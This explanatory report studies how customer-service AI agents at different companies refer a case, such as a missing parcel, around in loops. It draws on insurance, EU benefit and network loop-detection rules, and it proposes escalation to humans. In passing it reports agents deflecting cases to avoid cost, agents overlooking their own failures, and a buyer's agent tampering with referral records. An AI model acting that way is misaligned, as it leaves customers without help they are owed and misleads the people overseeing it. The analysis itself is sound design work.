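The birthday rule counts only the month and day, so it doesn't favor older or younger parents. It has nothing to do with which plan deserves to pay. It works because both insurers can check the birthdays, neither can change them, and ties are rare. If the parents share a birthday, the plan that has covered its parent longer is primary. Over many families, the costs should roughly even out between the insurers.

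An equally plain rule for missing parcels could give the case to the retailer if it is still trading, otherwise to the payment provider, and to the carrier if neither can be reached. Every agent could apply this rule from the order record without asking another company. Unlike a rule based on birthdays, it always puts the retailer first, so the costs wouldn't even out. Retailers would probably accept it only if they could recover the money from the other companies, or if the law already made them responsible, as in the UK.

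Even a carefully ordered list of rules can be circular. The Kansas text describes a retired person on Medicare, the federal health program for older people, who also has a plan from a former employer and dependent coverage through a working spouse's plan. Medicare is secondary to the spouse's plan under federal law. The spouse's plan is secondary to the retiree plan because dependent coverage comes second. The retiree plan is secondary to Medicare because it is meant to supplement Medicare. Each rule makes sense on its own, but together they make every payer secondary to another, so none pays first.

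The NAIC broke the circle by reversing one of the three relations, so that the spouse's plan pays first, Medicare second and the retiree plan third. According to its drafting note, Medicare won't supply a figure for what it would have paid as the primary plan, and without that figure the retiree plan can't calculate its share. The spouse's plan can work out its own benefits most easily, and it could face penalties if it refused. When three agents refer a case in a circle, their companies could likewise give it to the one that can act with the information it already has. For a missing parcel, that is often the retailer, which has the order, the price and the buyer's address.

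### When every policy comes second

Insurers in other fields have created the same circle through "other insurance" clauses. Suppose two policies cover a loss of £9,000, and each has an *excess clause*, under which it pays only what the other leaves unpaid. If *a* is the first insurer's payment and *b* the second's, the clauses require

*a* = 9,000 − *b* and *b* = 9,000 − *a*.

Both clauses give the same equation, *a* + *b* = 9,000. They require the loss to be paid in full but don't determine who pays it, so each insurer can point to the solution in which it pays nothing.

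An *escape clause* is harsher, because it removes all cover if another policy covers the loss. If both policies have one, each insurer can argue that its own policy doesn't apply because the other's exists. If both arguments succeed, a person with two policies has less protection than a person with one.

Courts have generally refused to let two insurance policies cancel each other and leave the insured with nothing. In *Weddell v Road Transport and General Insurance* (1932), an English judge rejected such a reading of two motor policies. In *Lamb-Weston v Oregon Automobile Insurance* (1959), the Supreme Court of Oregon disregarded two conflicting clauses and divided the loss in proportion to the policies' limits. With limits of £10,000 and £20,000, the insurers would pay £3,000 and £6,000 of a £9,000 loss. Other American courts have divided such losses equally.

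This principle fits the parcel loop. If the retailer, the carrier and the payment provider each help only after another has done so, those conditions should cancel out, so that none of the companies can rely on them. But a court would decide this only after a customer sued, and few customers will sue over £60.

The model regulation forbids a health plan to call itself "always excess" or "always secondary" except where the rules allow it. A plan whose ordering rules don't comply generally becomes the primary one, so an insurer gains nothing by writing itself a favorable clause. A network of companies could use the same rule. If a member's agent always sends a type of case elsewhere without an agreed exception, that member would become the owner of those cases.

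### Thirty days, then equal shares

Health plans sometimes disagree about which of them is primary even when they have such a list, perhaps because their records differ on when coverage began. The model regulation gives them 30 calendar days to agree. If they don't, they must immediately pay the claim in equal shares and work out afterwards how much each owes, though no plan has to pay more than it would have as the primary plan. The Maryland Insurance Administration's draft regulation *Coordination of Benefits* (2026) keeps the same deadline and split.

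The 30 days begin only when the plans have all the information they need to pay. Magellan, which manages health benefits, may hold a claim until it has verified whether the patient has other coverage, unless a contract or state rule requires it to pay first. Until then, it treats the claim as "unclean", and most prompt-payment laws don't apply. Checking is reasonable because recovering a mistaken payment is tedious. But an agent that can stop the clock by asking another question can postpone its deadline indefinitely. For parcels, the clock should start at the first contact and stop only while the agents are waiting for the buyer to answer.

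An equal split can also reward the company at fault. If the carrier lost the £60 parcel, it pays only £20, and the retailer and the payment provider pay £20 each. They can each claim their £20 back from the carrier, but if a claim takes £15 of staff time, many won't bother. If neither claims, the carrier saves £40 by disagreeing. The companies can reduce this problem by settling in bulk. With 100 such parcels a month, the retailer would send the carrier one statement for £2,000 instead of 100 separate demands.

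### Provisional benefits in the European Union

The EU has a similar problem when, for example, a woman lives in Belgium and works in France, and the two countries' social security institutions disagree about which of them should pay her a benefit. Article 6 of *Regulation (EC) No 987/2009* (2009) requires the institution where she lives to pay provisionally, under its own rules. If she lived in neither country, the institution that first received her claim would pay.

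A different order applies when countries disagree about whose social security legislation covers a person. The country where the person works comes first, if they work in only one. The country of residence comes first for people who do part of their work there or don't work at all. For anyone else who works in several countries, it is the country whose legislation they first asked to be covered by. The EU therefore follows a fixed order and uses first contact only when that order gives no answer.

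The deadlines mostly concern the institutions, since the claimant already has some cover:

| Event | Time limit |
|---|---|
| National authorities may take the dispute to the Administrative Commission, a body for coordination between member states | No earlier than one month after the disagreement arises |
| The Commission tries to reconcile the two sides | Within six months |
| The institution that paid cash benefits sends a statement of the amount to the one found responsible | Within three months of the finding |

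The last limit comes from Article 73 of the same regulation, *Provisionally paid benefits in cash or contributions*. Once the institutions know which of them was responsible, the law treats that one as responsible from the date of the first provisional payment at the latest. An institution therefore concedes nothing by paying first, which removes one of the main reasons to refuse.

The regulation also covers claims that arrive at the wrong office in another country. Article 2 requires that office to forward the claim itself without delay and state when it first received it, and the responsible institution must use that date. The same rule for missing parcels would keep deadlines from running out during referrals. Under a seven-day limit like the one at Tekla Fabrics, if a buyer contacts the retailer's agent on day five and the case reaches the carrier on day twelve, the carrier would have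 to treat it as received on day five.

An EEC regulation from 1972, which the current one replaced, already provided for provisional payments when institutions disagreed. The Council of the EU's *Social security coordination* (2026) announced the final approval of revised EU coordination rules on September 28. ESIP's *The revision of EU social security coordination rules* (2026), a briefing on the April agreement, doesn't list Article 6 among the changes.

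The history of that revision supports acting first and agreeing later. *Reforming EU social security coordination* (Pape, 2026) describes how the Commission proposed it in 2016 and negotiators reached an agreement in April 2026. One of the main obstacles was which country should pay unemployment benefits to cross-border workers. Under the new rules, the country of employment pays for six months if the person worked there for at least 22 weeks. The old rule, under which the country of residence paid, stayed in force throughout the talks, so nobody had to wait ten years for a payment. Governments took that long to agree on who should pay, so a network of companies shouldn't make a buyer's refund depend on such an agreement.

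There seem to be no published figures on how often institutions use Article 6 or how quickly people receive the money. Unlike three companies, these institutions also have the advantage of binding law and a shared system for exchanging information, which connects about 3,400 of them in 32 countries, according to Pape.

### Responsibility along a chain of agents

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes rules for agents that pass work to one another. It reports no experiments.

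In their framework, if agent A gives a task to B and B gives part of it to C, B must check C's work and answer to A for the whole task, even if C is at fault. If C's failure costs A money, A claims from B under their agreement, and B claims from C under theirs. The buyer of the missing parcel would deal only with the retailer, and the retailer would recover the loss from the carrier it hired. UK consumer law already requires something close to this.

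Such a chain exists only if somebody has accepted the task. A referral doesn't create a link, because when the retailer's agent says "contact the carrier", it hasn't given the carrier anything to do. The payment provider also fits poorly, since neither the retailer nor the carrier has hired it to find parcels. So the framework could prevent an owner from passing a case on, but it needs something like a first-contact rule or a fixed order to assign one.

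For long chains, Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the human who set the task for new authority. Stopping is often right in safety-critical work, but in customer service an agent can stop every time to avoid paying, and asking the buyer what to do next looks much like a referral. Under the ownership guarantee, the agent could still ask, but its company would keep the case while it waited for an answer.

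The paper also considers a task passed back and forth between marginally qualified agents, which is nearly a deflection loop. Its remedies include a waiting period before an agent can bid for the task again and rising fees for passing it on. A waiting period alone would slow a parcel loop without ending it. The fees seem more useful, because referring a case currently costs a company almost nothing. The paper also suggests that the contract name a backup agent, which would take over automatically if the chosen agent missed a deadline. That would extend the guarantee to cases where the owner's system has failed, provided that the backup has accepted the role in advance.

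### Can an owner without authority do more than chase?

A skeptic could object that this gives the retailer a duty but no power. The retailer can't search the carrier's vans or order the carrier's staff to answer, so it will send reminders, and the buyer will wait as before, with a single company to complain to. The case's owner could end up like the humans Tomašev and colleagues warn about in automated systems, who have no real control and are there mainly to absorb the blame.

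Canada, the US and the EU reply that the owner often doesn't need the others' cooperation to help the customer. The retailer can refund the £60 now and argue with the carrier later, which solves the buyer's problem and leaves the dispute to two companies that can wait.

The American rules let an owner act without the other side's cooperation. If one plan follows the model regulation and the other insists on always being secondary, the complying plan must pay first. It must do so even if it should have been second, but in that case it pays only what it would have owed as the secondary plan. If the other plan won't supply the figures it needs, the complying plan assumes that the other's benefits are identical to its own, pays on that basis, and adjusts the payment if the real figures arrive within two years. If the patient still receives too little, the complying plan may have to advance the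 difference, and it then takes over the patient's right to claim the money from the other plan. The revised EU rules also let an institution act when another doesn't respond. If it asks whether a worker has a certificate of coverage from another country and gets no reply within 35 working days, it may proceed as if no certificate exists.

Acting first doesn't remove the need for agreement altogether. Companies no longer have to agree on each case, but they must agree beforehand that whoever pays can recover the money. Without that, the numbers discourage anyone from going first. Suppose a refund of £60 takes £10 of staff time, and a company that wasn't at fault recovers the refund in 90% of cases. Accepting the case then costs it on average

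£10 + 0.1 × £60 = £16,

while a referral might cost £1. If the company at fault also has to repay the staff time, the average falls to 0.1 × £70 = £7. That is still more than £1, so the scheme would need a charge of over £6 for each unjustified referral before accepting became the cheaper choice.

A more serious limit is that Article 6 protects a person "who could claim benefits if there was no dispute". The institutions agree, in effect, that someone owes the money and argue only about who. In the parcel case, the companies may doubt that anyone owes the buyer anything, because the scan shows a delivery and some buyers lie. If the owner always paid first, it would pay those buyers too, so it has to judge the claim before paying provisionally. For small sums, it could skip most of this check and accept some fraud to settle cases faster.

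Money is also an unusually easy remedy to provide, since £60 from the retailer is worth as much to the buyer as £60 from the carrier. If the parcel contained a passport, a refund wouldn't help much, and only the carrier can search its depot. If a credit agency holds a false record of a debt, the bank can't correct it by paying someone. In those cases the objection is largely right. The owner can keep the case open, record every unanswered request and schedule the next one, but the owner needs a person who can order the other organization to act.

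## Detecting a loop while it is happening

A company can own a missing-parcel case and still not notice that the case is in a loop. If the retailer's agent refers a buyer to the carrier on Monday and the buyer returns on Friday, the agent needs to recognize that this is the same case and that nothing has changed. Four kinds of detector can help.

| Detector | What it stores | When it fires | What it misses |
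|---|---|---|---|
| Hop limit | The number of referrals so far | The number reaches the limit | Stalemates, and loops that haven't yet reached the limit |
| Visited list | Every organization that has held the case | An organization finds itself on the list | Stalemates, and chains that never return |
| Progress check | The facts behind each organization's last decision | The case returns with the same facts | Stalemates, and returns with a change that only looks relevant |
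| Probe | Which organization each one is waiting for | A probe comes back to the organization that started it | Cases that keep moving |

Standards for telephone and web traffic between separate operators already include hop limits, visited lists and progress checks, and they describe in detail how each can fail. Probes come from research on databases spread over several computers. There seems to be no published test of any of these four methods on cases that pass between different companies' AI agents.

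### Counting referrals

Internet telephony uses a hop limit. A request to start a call travels through servers called proxies, which may belong to different operators. *SIP* (Rosenberg, 2002), the standard for setting up such calls, requires the caller's software to attach a counter that normally starts at 70. Each proxy subtracts one before it forwards the request. A proxy that receives a request with the counter at zero rejects it with the error "Too many hops".

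The first agent to receive a parcel case could attach a counter set to three, and each agent that refers the case would subtract one. An agent that receives the case with the counter at zero would have to either accept the case or pass it to a person.

The counter reveals almost nothing about the buyer, and it works no matter how much the companies' rules differ. But it is slow to stop a loop. With a limit of five referrals, a buyer sent back and forth between the retailer and the carrier visits each company three times before the counter ends the loop. The counter also provides little information about the cause. The IETF (2006), which develops internet standards, noted in a draft that the "Too many hops" error didn't contain enough information for a diagnosis.

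Rosenberg chose a limit of 70 because it was high enough never to stop a legitimate request but low enough to limit the load from a loop. That is far too high for parcel cases, because a buyer may lose a day with each referral, while a proxy forwards a request almost instantly. The standard advises using lower values only where the sender knows the layout of the network. A referral map shows the equivalent layout for cases.

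### Choosing the limit

Suppose 5% of cases are unowned and no organization in the network will ever accept them. In the other 95%, each organization that receives the case accepts it with probability 0.6, independently of the others. With a limit of three referrals, four organizations see a case before it stops. All four decline an ordinary case with probability

0.4⁴ ≈ 0.026.

The limit therefore stops all the unowned cases and about 2.6% of the ordinary ones. The share of stopped cases that are truly unowned is

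0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.026) ≈ 67%.

Raising the limit to five referrals increases this share to about 93%, but every unowned case then goes through two more pointless referrals. The table shows the trade-off for 10,000 cases, of which 500 are unowned.

| Limit | Ordinary cases stopped | Share of stopped cases that are unowned | Extra referrals for each ordinary case spared by raising the limit by one |
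|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,520 | 25% | 2 |
| 2 | 608 | 45% | 3 |
| 3 | 243 | 67% | 5 |
| 4 | 97 | 84% | 10 |
| 5 | 39 | 93% | 23 |

The last column is useful for choosing a limit. Raising the limit from three to four lets 146 ordinary cases find an acceptor instead of stopping. But it also adds a referral for 743 cases (the 500 unowned ones and 243 ordinary ones), or about five extra referrals for each case spared a review by a person. The limit should be four if a review costs as much as eight referrals, counting the buyer's time as well as the companies', but three if it costs only as much as four.

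Stopping an ordinary case isn't necessarily a mistake. After four companies have turned a buyer away, the buyer may prefer to deal with a person rather than a fifth company, even if the fifth would have said yes.

The independence assumption matters more than the choice between three and five. Suppose half of the ordinary cases are easy, with an acceptance probability of 0.9, and half are hard, with a probability of 0.3. The average is still 0.6, but 12% of ordinary cases now reach the limit of three because the hard ones keep getting refused, and only about 30% of the stopped cases are unowned. A limit of five raises that share only to 47%. A network should therefore guess an initial limit, have people review the stopped cases, and adjust the limit based on what they find.

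The effect of a referral limit also depends on the size of the network. With three companies and fixed rules, a limit of two referrals loses nothing, because a third would send the case back to a company it has already visited.

### Recognizing a case when it returns

A visited list can stop a case the first time it returns to an agent. Content delivery networks (CDNs), companies that keep copies of websites on servers close to users, use one for web traffic. A website may use several CDNs, and someone can accidentally set them up to forward the same request to each other forever. *Loop Detection in Content Delivery Networks (CDNs)*, by Ludin, Nottingham and Sullivan of Akamai, Fastly and Cloudflare (2019), defines a field called CDN-Loop that travels with each request. Every CDN adds its own identifier to the field before it forwards the request. If a CDN finds its own identifier on an incoming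 request, it has handled that request before.

In the parcel case, the retailer's agent would add the retailer to the list and refer the buyer to the carrier. The carrier and the payment provider would do the same. When the buyer came back to the retailer, its agent would find the retailer on the list and stop the case after three referrals.

A single company can end a loop by checking the list, but only if every company in the loop preserves it. If the carrier's system discards the list whenever it opens a ticket, the retailer's entry is lost in every round before the case returns to the retailer. Ludin and colleagues warn that CDNs may have to explicitly protect the field from removal by their own software. They also forbid CDNs to let customers change the field, since a customer's settings may have caused the loop.

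The web already had a field, Via, for recording a request's path, but CDNs couldn't rely on it to find loops because some servers used it for other purposes and switched off features when it was present. Companies that share cases could create the same problem by putting the visited list in a general notes field, which staff may edit and other software may read. It is safer to keep the list in a separate field used only for that purpose.

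The list can also be false. Any sender can write a CDN-Loop field, so Ludin and colleagues advise CDNs not to trust its contents. A buyer's agent might delete the retailer's entry so that the retailer considers the case again, or add false entries to reach a person sooner. Each company could sign its entry so that others would notice a forgery, but an agent could still delete entries. The web standard permits signatures but doesn't define them.

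### Checking whether anything is new

A plain visited list also blocks justified reasons for sending a case back, such as when a buyer returns to the retailer with the carrier's written confirmation of the loss.

Internet telephony has the same problem, and Rosenberg distinguishes a *loop*, which is an error, from a *spiral*, which isn't. A request loops if it comes back to a proxy with nothing changed that affects the proxy's decision, and spirals if something relevant has changed. For example, a call to Joe may go through his company's proxy to his computer, which forwards it to Bob at the same company. The call then returns to the proxy, but this is a spiral because the call is now for Bob and the proxy sends it somewhere new.

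Sparks, Lawrence and colleagues (2008), in *Addressing an Amplification Vulnerability in Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Forking Proxies*, specify how a proxy can tell them apart:

1. When the proxy forwards a request, it computes a short code from every field that affected its decision.
2. It attaches the code to its own entry in the request's list of proxies.
3. If the request returns, the proxy finds its entry and computes the code again.
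4. If the two codes match, the request has looped, and the proxy rejects it. If they differ, the proxy continues.

The retailer's agent could do this with the facts its refund rule depends on. Suppose there are three: whether the tracking page shows a delivery, whether 48 hours have passed since the delivery scan, and whether the carrier has confirmed the loss. On the buyer's first visit, the answers are yes, no, no. If the buyer returns after three days, the second answer has changed to yes, so the agent should look at the case again. If the buyer returns a week later and none of the answers has changed since the last visit, the case is in a loop.

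The check still allows only a few returns. If facts can change from no to yes but never back, a rule with *m* facts allows at most *m* justified returns. In this example it allows two, because one of the facts is yes from the start.

The facts included in the code must be chosen carefully. If the retailer leaves out the carrier's confirmation, its agent will treat a case that comes back for good reason as a loop. If it includes the time of contact or the wording of the buyer's message, the case will look new every time it comes back, and the check will never detect a loop. Sparks and colleagues give implementers a good test: the code must change with any field that the proxy uses to choose a destination. The code should therefore include whether 48 hours have passed, but not the exact time.

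### Judging progress from the messages

A company without such a list of facts has to judge from the messages whether its agents are making progress. George, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Cycle Detection in Agentic Applications*, tested ways to automate this on 1,575 runs of a three-agent stock-market assistant. They labeled 57 runs as bad cycles, in which the agents either regenerated information they already had or ran into a limit on repeated steps.

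| What the software looked for | Bad cycles found, out of 57 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Unusually frequent transitions between steps | 25 | 525 |
| Repeated sequences of steps | 50 | about 115 |
| Outputs with similar content | 52 | 267 |
| Repeated sequences, confirmed by similar content | 49 | about 30 |

Counting transitions worked badly because healthy agents also often repeat some steps. The similarity check found the most cycles but raised many false alarms, mainly because price data for two different companies looked alike. It might also confuse the tracking histories of two parcels. Requiring both a repeated sequence and a similarity match removed most of the false alarms and missed only one more cycle than checking for repeated sequences alone.

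These results are probably optimistic, since George and colleagues report the settings that worked best on these same runs. Bad cycles were also fairly common, at 3.6% of runs. If only 0.5% of a retailer's cases were loops, the combined method, with the same error rates, would find about 43 of the 50 loops in 10,000 cases. It would also raise nearly 200 false alarms, so fewer than one in five alarms would be correct. A check based on the facts behind a decision should do better wherever the company can write those facts down.

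### Sending a probe along a chain of waits

In a stalemate, nobody refers the case, so there are no referrals to count. *Distributed Deadlock Detection* (Chandy, Misra and Haas, 1983) describes how the waiting parties can detect the stalemate themselves, without anyone seeing the whole network.

One way to detect a loop is to send small messages called probes, each naming the party that started the search, the sender, and the receiver. A loop exists if, for example, the retailer is waiting for the carrier's findings, the carrier is waiting for the payment provider to confirm what the buyer paid, and the payment provider is waiting for the retailer's final answer.

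1. The retailer, after waiting for three days, sends the probe (retailer, retailer, carrier).
2. The carrier is waiting too. It notes that the retailer depends on it and sends (retailer, carrier, payment provider).
3. The payment provider is also waiting, so it sends (retailer, payment provider, retailer).
4. The retailer receives a probe that it started itself, which means that it is ultimately waiting for itself.

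If the carrier had been working on the case, it would have discarded the probe and the search would have ended. Each company only needs to know whom it is waiting for and whose searches have already reached it. One search uses at most one probe for each ordered pair of parties, or six for three companies. Waiting before starting a search avoids needless traffic, because most delays end by themselves.

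Chandy and colleagues prove that the method finds every deadlock of this kind and never reports a false one. They assume that messages eventually arrive, and in the order the sender sent them. They also assume that each party correctly identifies whom it is waiting for, and that even a party whose system has failed still passes probes on. A probe would stop at a carrier that marks a case as "pending" without recording what it needs.

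A returning probe proves a stalemate only if no party has an alternative to what it is waiting for. Chandy and colleagues have a second method for cases with alternatives. The retailer sends a query, and each idle party forwards the query to everyone who could release that party. A party answers the first query it receives only if it has stayed idle since then and has received answers to all the queries it forwarded. If the retailer receives answers to all the queries it sent, nobody in the group can proceed.

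Neither method detects a deflection loop, because an agent that keeps referring a case isn't idle. Chandy and colleagues describe the broader problem. If one process waits for another that is stuck in an endless computation, deciding whether the wait will end amounts to the halting problem, which no program can solve in general. They therefore treat a busy process as one that might still answer. Catching a case that keeps moving between agents requires hop limits and visited lists.

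Probes are unnecessary if one system controls all the agents. *SyncPlan* (You, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used a central coordinator to plan the moves of agents in two video games, including which agents should wait for which. It searched the resulting wait-for graph for cycles at every frame and made a new plan whenever it found one. The retailer and the carrier have no such coordinator, so they would have to exchange probes or rely on time limits.

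### Automatic replies that answer each other

E-mail was an early setting in which programs from different organizations could talk to each other indefinitely. If two people are on holiday and one's out-of-office reply reaches the other, it can trigger a second reply, which triggers a third. Moore (2004), in *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail*, sets out rules to prevent this:

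- An automatic reply should carry a label, "Auto-Submitted", and a program shouldn't reply to a message that has it.
- An absence notice shouldn't go to the same sender more than once in several days, normally seven, however many messages that sender writes.
- A reply from an automated service should include the address of the person who maintains it.

AI agents can't adopt the rule against answering labeled messages, because a buyer's agent and a retailer's agent often have good reason to talk. But the label would still let each company set stricter limits when nobody on the other side is likely to lose patience.

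The seven-day rule would work well for referrals. An agent that has told a buyer to contact the carrier about an order shouldn't repeat that answer within a week unless the facts have changed. If the buyer asks again in that time, the agent would have to do something else. The retailer can apply this rule using only its own records.

However, according to TianPan.co, repetition checks designed for human customers, such as counting identical messages, fail on agents because the agents rephrase instead of repeating themselves. It suggests limiting the number of turns and checking whether the set of proposed solutions is getting smaller. If an invoice dispute starts with a refund, a credit and a replacement invoice as options and all three are still open after eight messages, the agents aren't making progress. TianPan.co also suggests that a company that can't tell whether the other side is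 software should assume that it is once a conversation has more turns than 99% of the company's conversations with people. These proposals are sensible, but the post reports no tests of them.

### One case with several case numbers

Every detector that follows a case between companies needs to recognize it as the same case, but each company usually opens a ticket with its own number and starts a new history.

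In internet telephone networks, some intermediaries end the incoming call request and create a new one instead of forwarding the original. The 2002 standard allowed them to give the new request a fresh counter of 70 and omit the list of earlier proxies, so an endless loop could form even if every operator followed the standard. *Loop Detection Mechanisms for Session Initiation Protocol (SIP) Back-to-Back User Agents (B2BUAs)* (Kaplan and Pascual, 2014) reports that such loops had occurred numerous times and had caused service outages.

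Some manufacturers tried to compensate by counting how often the same value came back. Kaplan and Pascual consider such checks brittle, because it is hard to define how many appearances are "too many" if some returns are legitimate. Their simpler rule lets an intermediary create a new request, provided it copies the old counter and subtracts one. A carrier could likewise keep its own ticket number as long as it also kept the shared case identifier and the referral count.

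Rosenberg gives each call a globally unique identifier and recommends making it random and keeping it if the caller has to try another address. A random identifier would suit cases too, because it reveals nothing about the buyer. The first company contacted could create it. Companies could instead use the tracking number, which the retailer and the carrier both have, but the payment provider may have only its own transaction number. One tracking number may also cover two problems, such as a late delivery and a damaged item.

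### When the customer carries the case

In the parcel loop, the buyer takes the case from company to company, so any counter or list reaches the next company only if the buyer passes it on.

Telephone networks have a close equivalent called a redirect. The server sends the caller's software another address to try instead of forwarding the call itself. Two addresses can redirect to each other, so the caller's software keeps a list of the addresses it has tried or still has to try, and never adds the same one twice. If it runs out of addresses, the call fails.

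A buyer's agent could keep such a list, but it might need to return to a company, and would do so only when it had something new to show. It could also record each refusal and its reason, which the next company may want to see. Human buyers can't be expected to keep such records, so a referral should come with a link or short code for them to pass on. The code could hold the case identifier, the referral count and the visited list, with a signature to prevent changes.

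Many buyers will lose the code, but the retailer can still store the order number with each referral it makes and look for a match when someone gets in touch. This catches any loop that passes through the retailer, as long as the buyer mentions the order, and requires no agreement with another company. It can't catch a loop between the carrier and the payment provider, because the retailer never sees it.

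### Cases that split

A hop limit caps the length of a chain but not the number of chains a case can produce. Telephone proxies can *fork* a request, sending it to several addresses at once. Sparks and colleagues describe two proxies that each send two copies of every request to the other. With a limit of 70 hops, one call could generate 2⁷¹ − 1 requests. In a real test with a limit of 20 and more than two proxies, they estimated that the requests generated by a handful of messages would have continued for almost ten days.

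Sparks and colleagues' progress check would end the two-proxy version after 14 messages. But if ten addresses each forward to all ten, paths take so long to repeat that one call still produces 9,864,100 requests. They therefore also limit how many branches of a request can be active at once.

Customer cases also split, though they won't multiply this fast. The retailer's agent might turn a missing parcel into a delivery complaint and a refund request, each with its own counter. If every referral split the case in two, a limit of three referrals would allow 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 contacts. It would be better to give the whole case one allowance of referrals and divide what remains among the parts. Each part would also need to carry the original case identifier, or the companies couldn't tell that the parts belonged together.

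### Keeping the path private

A visited list may reveal more than the next company needs. A buyer isn't harmed if a carrier learns that they have spoken to a retailer, but they might be if a retailer learns that they have contacted a debt adviser. The list can also expose information about the companies, such as how their departments pass cases around.

Kaplan and Pascual report that some telephone operators deliberately reset the counters to hide how many hops a request had made. They accept that this conflicts with loop detection and let administrators decide which matters more. Visited lists reduce this conflict because a company only has to recognize its own entry. Ludin and colleagues allow a CDN to use a pseudonym instead of its name. Companies that share cases could instead add a new random mark to each case and keep a private record of their own marks. The next company would then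 learn how many organizations had held the case, but not which ones. If the case stopped, the person reviewing it would still need a way to trace the marks back to the companies.

### Turn limits in agent frameworks

Frameworks for building agents already have built-in limits. LangGraph, which George and colleagues used for their stock-market assistant, has a recursion limit that ends a run with an error after a certain number of steps. According to *The Closed-Loop Escalation Bug*, a practitioner's post on tianpan.co, OpenAI's Agents SDK can similarly limit repeated handoffs. The post recommends a separate limit of three to five handoffs per conversation, because a loop can waste a lot of processing before it reaches a limit on total text.

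The same post describes a ledger of handoffs, stored outside any agent's memory, which a supervising program reads before each routing decision. A conversation can't return to an agent it has just left unless the supervisor accepts a reason. The company also counts, for each pair of agents, how often a conversation goes from one to the other and soon comes back. This combines a hop limit, a visited list and a form of progress check, and it is practical because one company runs the supervisor and all the agents.

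These limits don't catch a loop between companies, because each limit applies to a single run or conversation. Suppose the retailer, the carrier and the payment provider each set a limit of 25 steps, and each agent needs four steps to look up the parcel and refer the buyer. After ten rounds, the agents have taken 120 steps, but no single run has taken more than four. Every run also ended normally, with an answer to the buyer. Lowering the limit wouldn't help, since an agent needs those four steps even for a case it accepts.

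### A case may have no destination

A telephone request is addressed to a particular person, so a loop means somebody set up the route wrongly. The network can reject the request and an engineer can correct the route, but a missing-parcel case that no company accepts has no correct route to restore.

Unlike telephone proxies, companies save money by passing a case on, and a hop limit can strengthen that incentive. If the company holding the case when the counter reaches zero has to keep it, each company has a reason to refer the case quickly, while referrals are still allowed. Reaching the limit should therefore stop the referrals without deciding which company owns the case.

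A loop alarm has to reach a person who can decide the case or assign it to someone. A telephone network can end a loop by returning an error to the caller, but if an agent tells a buyer that the case has exceeded its referral limit and then closes the chat, it has deflected the buyer again.

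## Escalating to a person who can decide

*Escalation* means passing a case to a person or body with authority to decide it or assign it to an owner. Companies have to set their own rules for when a case escalates, who receives it, what that person may decide, and by when. They can't take these rules from the technical standards, because none of the five agent protocols that Kang and Diponegoro checked defines escalation to a human. One of them, the Model Context Protocol, lets a tool request input from its user, but a buyer who types in a missing order number gains no authority over the case.

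### Five triggers

| What triggers escalation | Cases it misses | Cases it escalates needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| The customer asks for a person | Customers who give up, or don't know they can ask | Simple questions that the agent would have answered |
| The case has been open too long | Urgent cases, until the time runs out | Slow cases that were about to end well |
| A loop detector fires | Customers who leave after the first referral | Returns with a new fact that the detector doesn't track |
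| The stakes are high | Cases whose stakes nobody mentioned | Serious-sounding cases with a routine answer |
| The agent is in doubt | Cases that the agent gets wrong with confidence | Cases that the agent could have handled |

A customer's request for a person is hard to refuse, because the customer has already concluded that the agent isn't helping. It can also be expensive to grant. *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a state bill, cites a company's 2024 survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a live person than talk to an AI assistant immediately. Agents have improved since then, and people don't always do what they say in surveys. But if 10% of 10,000 daily customers asked for a person, at 20 minutes each, a company would need 56 employees with six productive hours a day. Where the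 law allows it, an agent could try once to answer before transferring the customer, as long as a second request always succeeds. A customer's own software agent complicates this, since it loses nothing by asking for a person every time.

A stalemate may produce neither a request nor a referral, so the best trigger for escalating it is the time since first contact. A company can use its records to choose a time limit. If it escalates every case still open when 95% of ordinary cases have ended, it escalates 500 of every 10,000 ordinary cases. Waiting until 99% have ended reduces that to 100, but stuck cases also wait longer.

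A £60 parcel may contain medication, so high stakes are easy to overlook. Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*, a commentary on New York City's draft rules, describes a complaint from a pharmacy customer who spent more than four minutes yelling at an automated phone system to leave information the pharmacy needed to fill a prescription. The customer didn't insist on speaking to anyone and would have accepted a voicemail inbox. An escalation trigger based on requests for a person or on the sum at stake could miss this case, so an agent should also ask what will happen if the problem takes another week to resolve.

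### Whether an agent knows when to stop

There seems to be little public evidence on how well customer-service agents judge when to transfer a case to a person. The nearest findings come from experiments that tested other skills. Some agents in EntCollabBench carried on alone, and the reviewing agent in the sales experiment approved faulty messages. These results suggest that agents can overlook their own failures.

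Even a fairly good judge would create a lot of work. Suppose 200 of 10,000 daily cases need a person. An agent that recognizes 80% of these, and wrongly doubts itself on 5% of the rest, escalates

160 + 490 = 650 cases.

Only a quarter of the escalated cases need a person, and another 40 cases that need one are never escalated. If the agent needlessly escalates only 1% of ordinary cases, the total number of escalations falls to 258. Ordinary cases are so numerous that the rate of needless escalation largely determines the workload.

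Prices affect this judgment too. According to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026), the software company Zendesk no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes, which makes escalation cheaper for the companies that use its agents. But a vendor that earns a fee only when its agent finishes the conversation has a reason to build agents that keep trying instead of escalating. It seems safer to treat the agent's doubt as an additional trigger and to let requests, time limits and loop detectors start an escalation without the agent's approval.

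### What the person may decide, and by when

A person who must follow the agent's rules will reach the same answer as the agent, but more slowly. For the missing parcel, the retailer's employee needs the power to accept the case even if the agent's rules exclude it, to pay a refund up to a set limit, and to issue a refusal that gives reasons and that the buyer can appeal. A limit of £200 would cover the £60 parcel and many others, and larger refunds could go to a manager.

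The employee also needs the history of the case, including each company's reasons for referring it. Otherwise the buyer has to explain everything again, and the employee may well suggest contacting the carrier.

Companies should set separate deadlines for the first contact and for the decision, because an employee who answers in two minutes can still take a month to decide. For example, the retailer could promise contact within one business day and a decision within five. It also needs a default for missed deadlines, such as paying any refund below the limit, so that the case doesn't stall with an employee as it did between two agents.

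### A person on one side and an agent on the other

Suppose the retailer escalates the missing parcel case to an employee, who sees that only a search of the depot will help and contacts the carrier. The carrier's agent replies and applies the same rule it applied to the buyer. The employee can overrule the retailer's agent but not the carrier's. If the employee gives up and tells the buyer to try the carrier directly, the loop starts again.

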